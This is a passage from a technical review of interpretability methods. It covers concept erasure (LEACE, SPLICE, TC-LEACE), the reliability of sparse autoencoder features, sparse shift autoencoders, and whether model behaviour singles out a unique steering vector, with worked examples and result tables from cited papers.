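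He and colleagues tested their theorem on chest X-rays, with numbers close to those in the example. They wanted activations that doctors could use to diagnose a collapsed lung but did not reveal whether the patient had a chest tube, a sign of earlier treatment. Of the X-rays with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. They scored classifiers by the chance of ranking a random X-ray with a collapsed lung above a random one without, where 0.5 is guessing. Erasing tube information with LEACE lowered a linear classifier's score from 0.907 to 0.731. Collapsed lungs with a tube became harder to detect than those without, just as positive polite reviews look less polite than negative polite ones after erasure. A non-linear classifier's score fell only slightly, from 0.918 to 0.897.

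The tube also remained detectable after erasure. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the best attacker scored 0.771, down from 0.870 before erasure. A common check, training and testing a linear classifier on the data used to fit LEACE, would have missed this because that classifier scores exactly 0.5 by construction. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) also found that low linear leakage overall does not generally imply low leakage once the other label is known.

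Erasing a concept using the label of every text can make the concept easier to detect. *LEACE* includes a version that uses these labels. For a yes-or-no concept, it subtracts v from each text that has the concept, then shifts all texts by a constant. Before that shift, a positive but rude review ends up with a politeness of −0.8, which reveals its sentiment because no other review has that value. When He and colleagues applied an edit of this kind to the X-rays, a non-linear attacker who knew the diagnosis detected tubes better than from the unedited activations. The attacker's score rose by 0.066 to 0.142, depending on the model.

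### What newer methods preserve

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proposed SPLICE, which equalizes the class means of the unwanted concept while keeping the covariance between the activations and a second concept unchanged. In the example, SPLICE leaves the same quantity, c₂ − 0.8c₁, but multiplies it by 2.8. This restores the full gap between polite and rude reviews, but it also increases the differences within each group by the same factor.

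Holstege and colleagues proved that SPLICE offers no advantage to an unregularized linear classifier trained from scratch on the edited activations. Such a classifier can rescale its inputs, so its predictions depend only on which direction the edit removed. SPLICE can help when the later layers stay frozen, as in a language model, because those layers were trained on signals of the usual size.

They tested this on prompts about people's jobs, such as "the plumber wanted that", and measured how strongly two scores for each job predicted the model's preference for "he" over "she". One score captured gender stereotypes (high for "plumber"), and the other captured the gender that is part of the word's meaning (high for "waiter", low for "waitress"). Each number is the factor by which the odds of "he" were multiplied for each additional unit of a score.

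| Last-layer edit | Llama 2 7B: stereotype | Llama 2 7B: fact | Llama 3 8B: stereotype | Llama 3 8B: fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 15.71 | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 | 0.82 | 13.43 |

Both methods removed most of the effect of stereotypes, and SPLICE kept more of the factual effect. But preserving a covariance did not preserve behaviour exactly. With SPLICE, the factual effect grew by about half in Llama 2 and fell by about 30% in Llama 3. Holstege and colleagues report that SPLICE sometimes fails in middle layers.

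He and colleagues changed the target of erasure instead. Their method, TC-LEACE, equalizes the means only among cases with the same value of the concept to be preserved. In the example, positive and negative reviews of equal politeness differ by a₁, so the method removes a₁ rather than v. Balanced data would also have given a₁. Removing a₁ leaves politeness intact, so sentiment unavoidably remains predictable from it.

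On the X-rays, TC-LEACE raised the linear classifier's score back to 0.865, and attackers who knew the diagnosis did no better than after LEACE (0.767 versus 0.771). The method relies on examples where one concept appears without the other, and one of its directions had to be estimated from only about 100 X-rays of tubes without collapsed lungs. On 85 pairs of facial attributes, most of them weakly associated, the improvement in accuracy was concentrated in the strongly associated pairs and was not statistically significant overall.

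### Measuring what a subspace contains

Accuracy after erasure gives only part of the picture, because it doesn't show what was in the removed part. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, combine four measures. A method first estimates a concept's subspace, meaning the set of directions that supposedly hold the concept. Linear probes then test the part of each activation inside the subspace and the part outside it:

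- **Retention** is the accuracy of predicting the concept from inside, and should be high.
- **Leakage** is the accuracy of predicting it from outside, and should be no better than guessing the most common class.
- **Purity** is the error rate for a second concept inside, and should be high.
- **Interference** is the error rate for the second concept outside, and should be no higher than before the removal.

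They used three separate sets of data to estimate the subspaces, train the probes and test them. Their text experiment used short biographies labeled with gender and one of 28 professions. The activations came from BERT, a masked language model, which learns to fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. All results are percentages.

| Subspace and method | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
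|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, probe weights | 99.3 | 98.7 | 70.0 | 25.5 |
| Gender, LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| Gender, ideal | 99.1 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| Profession, probe weights | 77.7 | 63.8 | 13.5 | 0.8 |
| Profession, LEACE | 76.0 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 15.1 |
| Profession, ideal | 74.7 | 30.0 | 46.5 | 0.9 |

A probe's weights were enough to read gender almost perfectly, but removing them barely reduced how well another probe could read gender from the rest. A subspace can therefore retain nearly all the information about a concept without being the only place where the model stores it. Naowarat and colleagues warn that earlier studies drew conclusions about the shape of concepts from subspaces chosen only for how much information they retain.

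Erasing gender with LEACE raised the error rate for profession by only about 1 percentage point, while erasing profession raised the error rate for gender from 0.9% to 15.1%. Naowarat and colleagues attribute this difference to gender taking up one dimension and profession many more. Co-occurrence probably contributes too. If some professions employ mostly women, the average activations of professions also differ along the gender direction, and LEACE removes those differences when it erases profession.

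The speech experiment used HuBERT, a model trained on audio, with phones (the sounds of speech) and speaker identity as the two concepts. Erasing one concept with LEACE hardly affected the other. Erasing phones raised the error rate for speakers from 20.1% to 21.2%, and erasing speaker identity raised the error rate for phones from 12.2% to 12.5%. The derivation predicts this for concepts that are nearly uncorrelated, as these are, because all speakers of a language use much the same sounds.

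Leakage was a bigger problem. After LEACE, a probe could still identify phones with 29.6% accuracy, compared with 7.8% for always guessing the most common one. It could identify speakers with 54.4% accuracy, compared with 2.7% for guessing. Naowarat and colleagues had estimated the subspace from 40 speakers and tested it on 40 others. When they estimated it from the same speakers they used to train the probe, leakage fell to the level of guessing.

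Using 1,172 speakers reduced the leakage to 39.7% with a 40-dimensional subspace. Enlarging the subspace to 500 of the 768 dimensions reduced leakage to 6.9% but raised the phone error rate to 17.1%. At 700 dimensions, leakage was 3.7%, but the phone error rate was 36.6%, three times the rate before any removal.

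## Whether sparse autoencoders can separate concepts without labels

Balanced data and minimal pairs require someone to know in advance which concepts matter, but sparse autoencoders (SAEs) require only activations. A researcher records hundreds of millions of activations from ordinary text and trains the SAE to reconstruct each one as a sum of a few learned directions. If those directions were concept directions, researchers would need labels only to name them.

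### What an SAE optimizes

The encoder turns an activation h into a list z of feature values, and the decoder turns the list back into an approximate activation ĥ:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The list is usually much longer than the activation, but the function σ sets most of its entries to zero and leaves none negative. Column i of W_dec, scaled to length 1, is the direction of feature i, and it is the vector a researcher would add to h to steer with that feature. In the simplest version, σ is a ReLU and training minimizes

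‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

where λ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty. Another common version, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest feature values.

To see why sparsity might help, suppose a model represents sentiment along a₁ = (1, 0) and politeness along a₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and no text expresses both. An SAE with these two directions reconstructs each activation with one feature. An SAE with the axes (1, 0) and (0, 1) reconstructs them equally well, but for a text with a politeness of 1 it uses 0.6 of one feature and 0.8 of the other. The sparsity penalty, which is the sum of these values, is then 1.4 instead of 1, so training favors the first SAE.

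If the data also includes texts that are both positive and polite, their activation is a₁ + a₂ = (1.6, 0.8). The two concept features describe this activation with a penalty of 2. A third feature pointing in the direction of (1.6, 0.8) describes it by itself, with a penalty of 1.79. If such texts are common and the SAE has a spare feature, using that feature for the combination lowers the loss. The sparsity penalty favors short descriptions of common activations, whether or not those descriptions separate the concepts.

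### When a sparse code is unique

Suppose first that the directions are known and that each activation is a sum of at most k of them. If two different codes gave the same activation, their difference would be a combination of at most 2k directions that sums to zero. The other terms, at most 2k − 1 of them, would have to cancel the term with the largest coefficient. Let μ be the coherence, the largest absolute dot product between any two directions. Each of the other terms can cancel at most a fraction μ of the largest one, so if (2k − 1)μ < 1, they can't cancel it completely and the code is unique.

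This condition is very strict. With μ = 0.6, as for a₁ and a₂, it holds only for k = 1. With k = 64, a typical setting for a TopK SAE, μ must be below 0.008. Even random directions in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions typically have dot products of about 0.036, which is well above that limit.

The restricted isometry property is more lenient. It requires every combination of a few directions to have roughly the same length as its list of coefficients:

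(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

where the columns of D are the directions and δ is small. Related concepts strain this condition too. If two directions have a dot product of 0.9, replacing one concept with the other changes the code by (1, −1), with a squared length of 2, but changes the activation by a squared length of only 0.2. A modest reconstruction error can then hide which of the two concepts was present.

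Joshi and colleagues argue that concepts such as truthfulness and harmlessness are correlated and therefore violate these conditions. Strictly, the conditions concern overlap, not co-occurrence. But co-occurrence can lead to overlap. In the word networks of Prieto and colleagues, words that occurred together ended up with aligned directions.

An SAE also has to learn the directions, which adds requirements on the data. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) notes that much of the classical work proves recovery only for data generated by a particular assumed process.

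### Recovery theorems for SAEs

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* that an SAE can recover the true concepts if they are so rare that almost every activation contains at most one. If the SAE has exactly as many features as there are concepts, recovering them is the only optimal solution. The theorem also requires the dot product between any two concept directions to be zero or negative. At most 2d directions in d dimensions can meet that requirement, so the theorem covers at most 8,192 concepts in a layer with 4,096 dimensions. The requirement also excludes the pentagon from *Toy Models of Superposition*, where neighbouring directions have a dot product of 0.31.

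When several concepts are active at once, SAEs generally fail to recover them. In one of Cui and colleagues' examples, three concept directions lie in a plane at angles of 120 degrees, with values 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because the three directions add up to zero, so the values 0.4, 0.2 and 0 give the same activation. But the SAE doesn't find those values either, even though they would reconstruct the activation exactly with only two features. Its encoder computes all the feature values in a single step and does not search for the best combination. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by O'Neill and colleagues that encoders of this kind cannot always find the best sparse code, even when the directions are recoverable.

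*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a training algorithm that adjusts each feature's bias during training to control how often the feature is active, instead of penalizing feature values. The paper proves that this recovers every concept if the activations are sparse, non-negative mixtures that follow its statistical model. A variant of the algorithm also found more consistent features than standard methods in a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. But checking whether a language model's activations follow the assumed statistical model would require already knowing the concepts.

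Artificial data avoid this problem. In tests reported in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 known features in such data. BatchTopK, a close variant that applies the limit on active features to a whole batch of activations, recovered only three, even though its reconstruction was good. When some of the true features were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other three types of SAE recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

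Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, set a lower bar: two training runs on the same data should give nearly the same directions and feature values. They proved that this holds, up to order and sign, if

- both runs reconstruct the activations well,
- the restricted isometry property holds for the combinations of features that actually occur, and
- the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations and with varied values, so that no two always appear together.

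They also proved that for some sets of directions, even stable ones, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different features.

Nelson and colleagues then made three cumulative changes to a TopK SAE. They allowed negative feature values, so that one feature can represent both a concept and its opposite. They then added a penalty for violating the isometry condition, and finally replaced the single-step encoder with a five-step one. The table shows the agreement between runs on artificial data with 4,096 random directions and on activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model. "Active features" is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either, and "directions" is the average cosine similarity between matched features.

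| Version | Artificial: active features | Artificial: directions | Pythia: active features | Pythia: directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| + negative values | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| + isometry penalty | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| + five-step encoder | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.80 |

The full method was almost perfectly stable on artificial data. On Pythia it was the least stable of the four, although it had the lowest reconstruction error. Nelson and colleagues attribute the instability on Pythia to difficulties in optimization. Another possibility is that Pythia's activations aren't sparse sums of a fixed set of directions.

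### Splitting, absorption and hedging

Even a perfectly optimized SAE can have features that do not match concepts. Researchers have described three common mismatches.

**Feature splitting** occurs when a larger SAE replaces one feature with several more specific ones. A small SAE might have a single feature for politeness, while a larger one might have separate features for thanks, apologies and formal titles. Neither set of features is wrong, but steering with the "thanks" feature would not steer politeness in general.

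**Absorption** occurs when a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives the example of one feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Suppose that these concepts have orthogonal directions of length 1 and that "lion" has the activation a_L + a_lion. Two separate features would represent it with a sparsity penalty of 2. If the "lion" feature points along a_L + a_lion instead, it can represent the activation with a penalty of 1.41 while the L feature stays inactive. Both reconstructions are perfect. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that, for a general concept and a specific one that implies it, more absorption lowers the sparsity loss. As a result, the L feature unpredictably fails to activate on some words that start with L, and the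 "lion" feature also promotes the letter L.

**Hedging** occurs when an SAE with too few features merges correlated concepts. In the reviews from the discussion of contrastive steering, 45% are positive and polite, 45% are neither, 5% are only positive, and 5% are only polite. Suppose for simplicity that the two directions are orthogonal and that the SAE has one feature. If that feature represents sentiment, the SAE's best reconstruction of politeness is a constant ½, which gives a squared error of 0.25 on every review. A feature halfway between the two directions reconstructs 90% of the reviews exactly and has a squared error of 0.5 on the rest, for an average of 0.05. Minimizing reconstruction error therefore favors the merged feature, and steering with it would change both concepts.

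In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that SAEs for language models almost certainly have fewer features than the models have concepts, and that many of those concepts are correlated. They suspect that hedging is a main reason SAEs do worse than methods that use labels. Widening the SAE reduces hedging but allows more splitting.

### Do different runs find the same features?

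Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on identical data in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched those of the same feature in the other SAE, with cosine similarities of at least 0.7. The SAEs for Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 features each, shared 42% of their features, while those for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 each, shared 30%. When they compared nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a given SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

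The features without a counterpart were often easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its nearest match in the other SAE responded to word fragments, often in other languages. Being able to describe a feature is therefore little evidence that it would appear in another run.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared, comparing only decoder directions. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% in at most 5%. The unstable features were active less often, and their descriptions more often concerned word fragments. Removing unstable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's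 predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many.

The share of unstable features depended heavily on the type of SAE. ReLU SAEs with a similar number of active features had almost no unstable features (0.3%), but explained 83% of the variance in the activations instead of 89%. Longer training reduced the share of unstable features, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

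The unstable features differed from run to run, but together they covered much the same subspace each time. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Their SAEs found the other 80 in nearly every run, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. An SAE can describe a plane with many sets of directions, and the starting weights determine which set it learns. Circular concepts such as the days of the week might cause the same ambiguity. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that they haven't shown every unstable feature arises this way.

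More data also makes features more reproducible, but slowly. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with one trained on 500 million. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the share of features that closely matched the larger run rose from 2% with 5 million activations to 29% with 50 million. For ReLU SAEs, it rose from 28% to 47%. The reconstructions were close to the reference with far less data. In two of the paper's three examples of matched pairs, the feature has the same index in both SAEs, so the runs probably shared their starting weights, and independent runs might agree even less. The paper's theorem that the features eventually converge relies on the assumption that the objective has only one best set of features.

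Runs that recover the true concepts will agree with each other, but agreement does not show that the runs have recovered those concepts. In the hedging example, every run would find the same merged feature.

### Learning from differences between texts

Joshi and colleagues' sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) trains on pairs of texts and learns to reconstruct the difference between their two activations, rather than each activation separately. They give the example of a "pretty pink round matte frame" and an "ugly grey round metallic frame". Each description involves five concepts, but only three of them change. Training doesn't require labels for which concepts changed.

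Let V be the set of concepts that change in at least one pair. If activations are linear in the concepts, the contribution of every other concept cancels in the subtraction, leaving

Δh = A_V Δc

where Δh is the difference between the activations, Δc lists the changes in the concepts in V, and the columns of A_V are their directions. The encoder r and the decoder q are both linear, apart from constants. There is no ReLU, since a concept can decrease as well as increase. Training solves

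minimize E‖Δh − q(r(Δh))‖² subject to E‖r(Δh)‖₀ ≤ β

where E is the average over pairs and ‖·‖₀ counts the non-zero entries. The limit β should equal the true average number of concepts that change in a pair. Because counting non-zero entries is hard to optimize, in practice Joshi and colleagues limit the sum of absolute values instead. They choose the limit by checking which settings give consistent results across random seeds.

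The theory rests on four assumptions:

1. Activations are a linear function of the concepts.
2. The directions of the concepts in V are linearly independent, so V cannot contain more concepts than the activation has dimensions.
3. The observed changes Δc span all the dimensions of V.
4. The changes are sufficiently diverse. For every concept in V, the pairs that leave it unchanged must between them change all the others. And when a set of concepts changes, the sizes of the changes must vary continuously, with no fixed relation between them.

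The first proposition covers training without the limit on non-zero entries. Under assumptions 1 to 3, a decoder equal to A_V, with a matching encoder, reconstructs every difference perfectly, so every optimal solution must too. Because the changes span all of V, the learned decoder must equal A_V L for some invertible matrix L. This recovers A_V only up to a linear map, which is not enough for steering.

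With the limit and the fourth assumption added, the second proposition shows that L can only reorder and rescale the concepts. The decoder's columns are then the concept directions, which can be used for steering. The proof relies on counting non-zero entries. A learned feature that mixes two concepts is non-zero whenever either changes, because continuous changes almost never cancel exactly. Mixing therefore cannot reduce the average number of non-zero entries, and the limit rules out an increase, so each feature must be non-zero exactly when one particular concept changes. If the feature for concept 1 also contained some of concept 2, it would be non-zero in pairs where concept 2 changes but concept 1 does not, and such pairs exist by the fourth assumption.

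### The diversity condition with three concepts

The condition does not require any pair to change one concept alone. Compare two collections of pairs, where {1, 2} stands for pairs that change concepts 1 and 2:

| Kinds of pair | Pairs that leave 1 unchanged | Pairs that leave 2 unchanged | Pairs that leave 3 unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {1, 3} | {2, 3} | {1, 3} | {1, 2} |
| {1, 2}, {3} | {3} | {3} | {1, 2} |

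The first collection meets the condition, because each entry in its row contains both of the other concepts. If the three kinds of pair are equally common, the true description has two non-zero entries per pair. Replacing concept 1 with the mixture c₁ + c₂ makes that entry change in all three kinds of pair instead of two, which raises the average to 2⅓ and exceeds the limit.

The second collection fails because the pairs that leave concept 1 unchanged never change concept 2, so the two always change together. Replacing concepts 1 and 2 with c₁ + c₂ and c₁ − c₂ gives two entries that, like the originals, are non-zero in the {1, 2} pairs and zero in the others. The number of non-zero entries stays the same, so SSAE training does not favor the true concepts. The SSAE can still isolate concept 3, since the {1, 2} pairs change both other concepts but not concept 3.

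### Experiments with shifts

The method worked as the theory predicts on artificial data that met the assumptions. With 10 concepts, up to seven of which changed in a pair, the average correlation between learned and true changes was 0.993, compared with 0.769 for a linear autoencoder without the sparsity limit.

Joshi and colleagues took language model activations from the last layer of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M. Four datasets contained about 100 to 200 word pairs each, and four came from existing collections of text. The scores below are for Gemma and measure the correlation between the best-matching features and the concept labels, where 1 is perfect. Gemma Scope is a public set of SAEs that Google trained on far more data.

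| Dataset | SSAE | Gemma Scope | TopK SAE | Linear probe (uses labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–French | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Masculine–feminine | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Language and gender, either or both changing | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| English–French or English–German | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
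| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| Biographies (gender and profession) | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.97 |

The SSAE beat the SAEs on every dataset, but most of the margins were small. In the first two datasets and TruthfulQA, only one concept changes, so they hardly test separation. The large gain came with the two language changes, whose directions should overlap because both involve the English vector. In Pythia, the SSAE barely beat a public SAE on the language changes (0.71 versus 0.70) and did worse than it on sycophancy.

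The SSAE's vectors also came closer to the true activation differences in held-out pairs that changed one concept. An English-to-French vector learned from words for occupations transferred well to words for household objects, whereas ordinary SAEs' vectors did no better than simple baselines. When the researchers steered Gemma's continuations of prompts such as "The CEO of the tech startup announced", the SSAE's gender vector produced female pronouns at a lower strength than Gemma Scope's did. The researchers had used gender labels to find the right feature. They also counted only gendered words, so the test doesn't show that other concepts stayed the same.

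Steering vectors can improve even when concept recovery gets worse. The theorem requires exactly as many features as there are changing concepts. With more features than that, the correlation scores on the four word datasets fell from 0.99 to between 0.70 and 0.76, but the best steering vectors matched the true differences more closely. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the correlation score is not enough to compare models.

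### Does text meet the assumptions?

The first difficulty is the assumption of exact linearity. The proof depends on perfect reconstruction and does not establish how quickly the guarantee weakens when activations are only roughly linear. Concepts arranged in a circle, such as the months, violate the assumption. Joshi and colleagues used the last layer partly because the theoretical case for linearity is strongest there. In Llama 3.1 8B, their steering vectors were most accurate at that layer and almost as accurate around layers 13 to 15.

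Whether the number of changing concepts stays within the limit depends on how researchers choose the pairs, even though activations have thousands of dimensions. Joshi and colleagues suggest that researchers could pair texts at random, for instance sentences from Wikipedia. Two random sentences differ in topic, people, places, grammar and much else, so over a large collection V could include nearly every concept the model represents. If the model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, the second assumption then fails. Choosing pairs that differ in only a few respects avoids this but brings back some of the supervision that the method was meant to replace.

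Continuity is the least realistic assumption for language. Many concepts are categorical, such as whether a word is English or French, or singular or plural. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not cover changes with a finite number of possible values. Suppose that two concepts, c₁ and c₂, can each change only by +1 or −1, and that 60% of pairs change both while 40% change one. The true description has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 non-zero entries on average. A description that uses c₁ + c₂ and c₁ − c₂ instead has one non-zero entry when both concepts change and two when only one changes. It averages 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4, so it is sparser than the true description, and the limit on non-zero entries does not exclude it. The word pairs for language and gender are categorical, so the theorem does not explain the SSAE's high scores on them.

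## Whether a model's behaviour singles out one steering vector

A steering vector can come from averages, probe weights or a sparse autoencoder, but researchers mostly judge it by adding it to the activations and looking at what the model writes. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that infinitely many other vectors would have the same effect, so the fact that a vector makes the text more polite does not show that it is the model's direction for politeness.

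### Directions that leave the output unchanged

Their argument concerns the logits o, the scores that a model gives to the words in its vocabulary before it converts them into probabilities. When the steering strength α is small,

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

Here J is the Jacobian, a matrix with one row for each word in the vocabulary and one column for each entry of the activation h. Each number in it is the rate at which one word's logit changes with one entry of h. If some vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + cv₀) = Jv for any number c, so to this approximation v + cv₀ changes the logits exactly as v does. The vectors that J sends to zero make up its null space, which has d − rank(J) dimensions, where d is the number of entries in h.

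For example, if an activation has three entries, the vocabulary has two words, and J has the rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) on some prompt, then the third entry has no effect on the logits. Adding α times either v = (1, 0, 0) or v + v₀ = (1, 0, 1) raises the first logit by α and leaves the second unchanged, although the two vectors point 45 degrees apart.

The algebra is correct for one prompt and a weak push. A stronger push can have effects that the Jacobian misses. For example, if a logit equals h₁ + h₃² and h₃ starts at 0, the derivative with respect to h₃ is 0, so h₃ looks irrelevant, but adding 2 to it raises the logit by 4. Venkatesh and Kurapath prove their result only for the linear approximation and leave the exact case to future work.

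### A different Jacobian for each prompt

A larger gap in the argument is that J changes with the prompt, because the later layers are not linear. The vectors v and v + v₀ are interchangeable only if v₀ lies in the null space of every prompt's Jacobian. Suppose a second prompt gives J the rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). With α = 1, v now changes the logits by (1, 0), while v + v₀ changes them by (1, 1). No direction leaves the logits unchanged for both prompts, although each prompt has one that does so for it alone. In a real model, a direction that doesn't affect the next word of an English recipe might strongly affect the next word of a French poem.

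A few prompts could be enough to remove the ambiguity. If every Jacobian in Llama 3.1 8B had a rank of only 57, and the null spaces for different prompts were unrelated, 72 prompts would leave no direction in the model's 4,096 dimensions that all the null spaces share. Each generated token adds a new context. Steering also changes the activations at earlier positions, which the model uses to generate later tokens, so a vector that doesn't affect the next word may still affect later text.

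Venkatesh and Kurapath reply that the directions invisible on every prompt depend on the model's weights, not on the choice of prompts. If such directions exist, more data will not help, because the variance of any unbiased estimate of v is unlimited along them. But their illustration assumes that such directions exist, which is the point in dispute. In it, the same 139 dimensions affect the output of Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, on every prompt, and the same 1,909 never do.

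The figures of 139 for Qwen and 57 for Llama are ranks of the activations recorded on 200 prompts, not ranks of J, as Venkatesh and Kurapath concede. Two hundred vectors can span at most 200 dimensions, so this method would have classed at least 95% of Llama's dimensions as unused whatever the model did with them. A second problem is that the rank of the activations reflects where activations vary, whereas the null space depends on where the output is sensitive. A model may be very sensitive to a direction in which its activations rarely vary.

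One could, in principle, measure the shared null space directly. For any v₀, the total squared change in the logits over a set of prompts is v₀ᵀ(ΣJᵀJ)v₀, where the sum runs over the prompts. For Llama, ΣJᵀJ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, and eigenvectors with eigenvalues near zero would be directions that hardly affect any of the outputs. There may well be many such directions, and the rank of 200 activations gives no estimate of how many.

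Venkatesh and Kurapath add an argument from symmetry. One can change a model's weights and its steering vector together without changing the output. Yao and colleagues used the same change of coordinates to distinguish directions from readouts. This symmetry matters when comparing vectors between models, but it creates no ambiguity when steering one model with fixed weights.

### Tests with random perturbations

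Venkatesh and Kurapath tested five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each, they wrote 50 pairs of contrasting prompts and computed the difference-in-means vector v. One formality pair asked for a professional email summarizing quarterly performance and a text to a friend about how the quarter went. They then perturbed v by adding a random vector orthogonal to it, and compared the text the model wrote when steered with v and with the perturbed vector. They measured the difference with Cohen's d, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. They treated values below 0.2 as negligible and concluded that the perturbed vectors worked almost as well as the originals, including on prompts with new topics and genres.

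A vector orthogonal to v need not lie in the null space. In the small example, (0, 1, 0) is orthogonal to v but changes the second logit. Venkatesh and Kurapath reason that a random vector lies mostly in the null space, which fills most of the activation space, and that the rest of the vector changes the output in no consistent direction. The second point is enough to explain why a random vector has little effect on the trait score. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with any given readout, so it moves that reading only about 1.6% as far as an equally long vector along the readout would. If the trait score depends on a few such readings, a random perturbation will hardly change it, even in a model where every direction affects the output.

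Two vectors can also get similar scores because neither has much effect. An earlier version of the paper gives reason to suspect this. It tested formality, politeness and humour, and included runs with only the random vector added, without v. Across the two models, the random vector achieved 95.6–101.5% of the extracted vector's "efficacy". If adding a random vector makes a model as formal as adding the formality vector does, the formality vector has probably done very little. The abstract of a workshop version, *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, instead presents 95–100% as evidence that steering vectors are not unique. In the truthfulness experiment by Rajendran and colleagues, by contrast, a random vector had almost no effect.

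The scoring may partly explain this. In that version, a program rated each text from 0 to 1 by its vocabulary, sentence length and style, and Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute some odd results to scores at the top of the scale. Once a text scores 1, further steering can't raise its score. Both models were also tuned to follow instructions, so they may write formally and politely even without steering.

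The same two explanations apply to the most striking result, Venkatesh and Kurapath's report that two vectors with a cosine of −0.54, an angle of about 123 degrees, produced similar scores. Both vectors could be steering the model, or both could be leaving the score unchanged. If the score follows a single readout, two vectors at that angle can have equal positive effects as long as neither has a cosine above 0.48 with the readout. Most of each vector would then change things the score does not measure. Similar scores are compatible with either explanation, so only a comparison with unsteered text can separate them.

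### What the logits show

A further test compared the logits themselves and included an unsteered baseline. Suppose the random perturbation is as long as v and nearly orthogonal to it, and the distance the logits move depends only on the length of the added vector. If adding v moves the logits by one unit, adding both v and the perturbation would move them by about √2 units, and the two steered results would be about one unit apart. Each of the two shorter distances should therefore be about 1/√2, or 0.71, of the longest.

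The ratios that Venkatesh and Kurapath report for Qwen range from 0.67 to 0.73, which can be predicted from the vectors' lengths without any null space. The perturbed logits also differed from the steered ones about as much as steering had changed the logits. That difference would be close to zero if the vectors were equivalent, and a large null space should at least have reduced it. If only 139 of Qwen's 2,048 dimensions affected the output, all equally, and v lay entirely within them, a random vector of the same length would move the logits about a quarter as far as v.

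So the perturbed vectors had a similar effect on the trait scores but not the same effect on the output, as one would expect if the perturbation changed the logits in ways unrelated to the trait.

### One score, many vectors

A weaker version of the argument holds without any assumption about the Jacobian. In the example with sentiment and politeness, the concept direction a₁ = (1, 0), the scaled readout (0.64, −0.48) and the difference in means from the unbalanced reviews, (1.48, 0.64), all raise sentiment by 1, but they change politeness by 0, −0.6 and +0.8 respectively. The last two vectors point about 60 degrees apart. A researcher who scores only sentiment will find all three equally good, even though every direction in this model affects the output. This ambiguity comes from the test, and scoring politeness too removes it.

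Researchers measure far fewer scores than a language model has dimensions. Suppose someone measures 20 traits, each of which depends on one linear readout. With these readouts as the rows of J, at least 4,076 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions remain free. Two vectors can differ along any of those and still produce the same scores. Good results on a limited set of tests therefore do not show that a vector is the only one that would produce them, or that it changes nothing else.

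*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) compared steering vectors built from seven types of prompt. The vectors often pointed in different directions, yet all seven types had a positive effect on average, and none was clearly better than the others.

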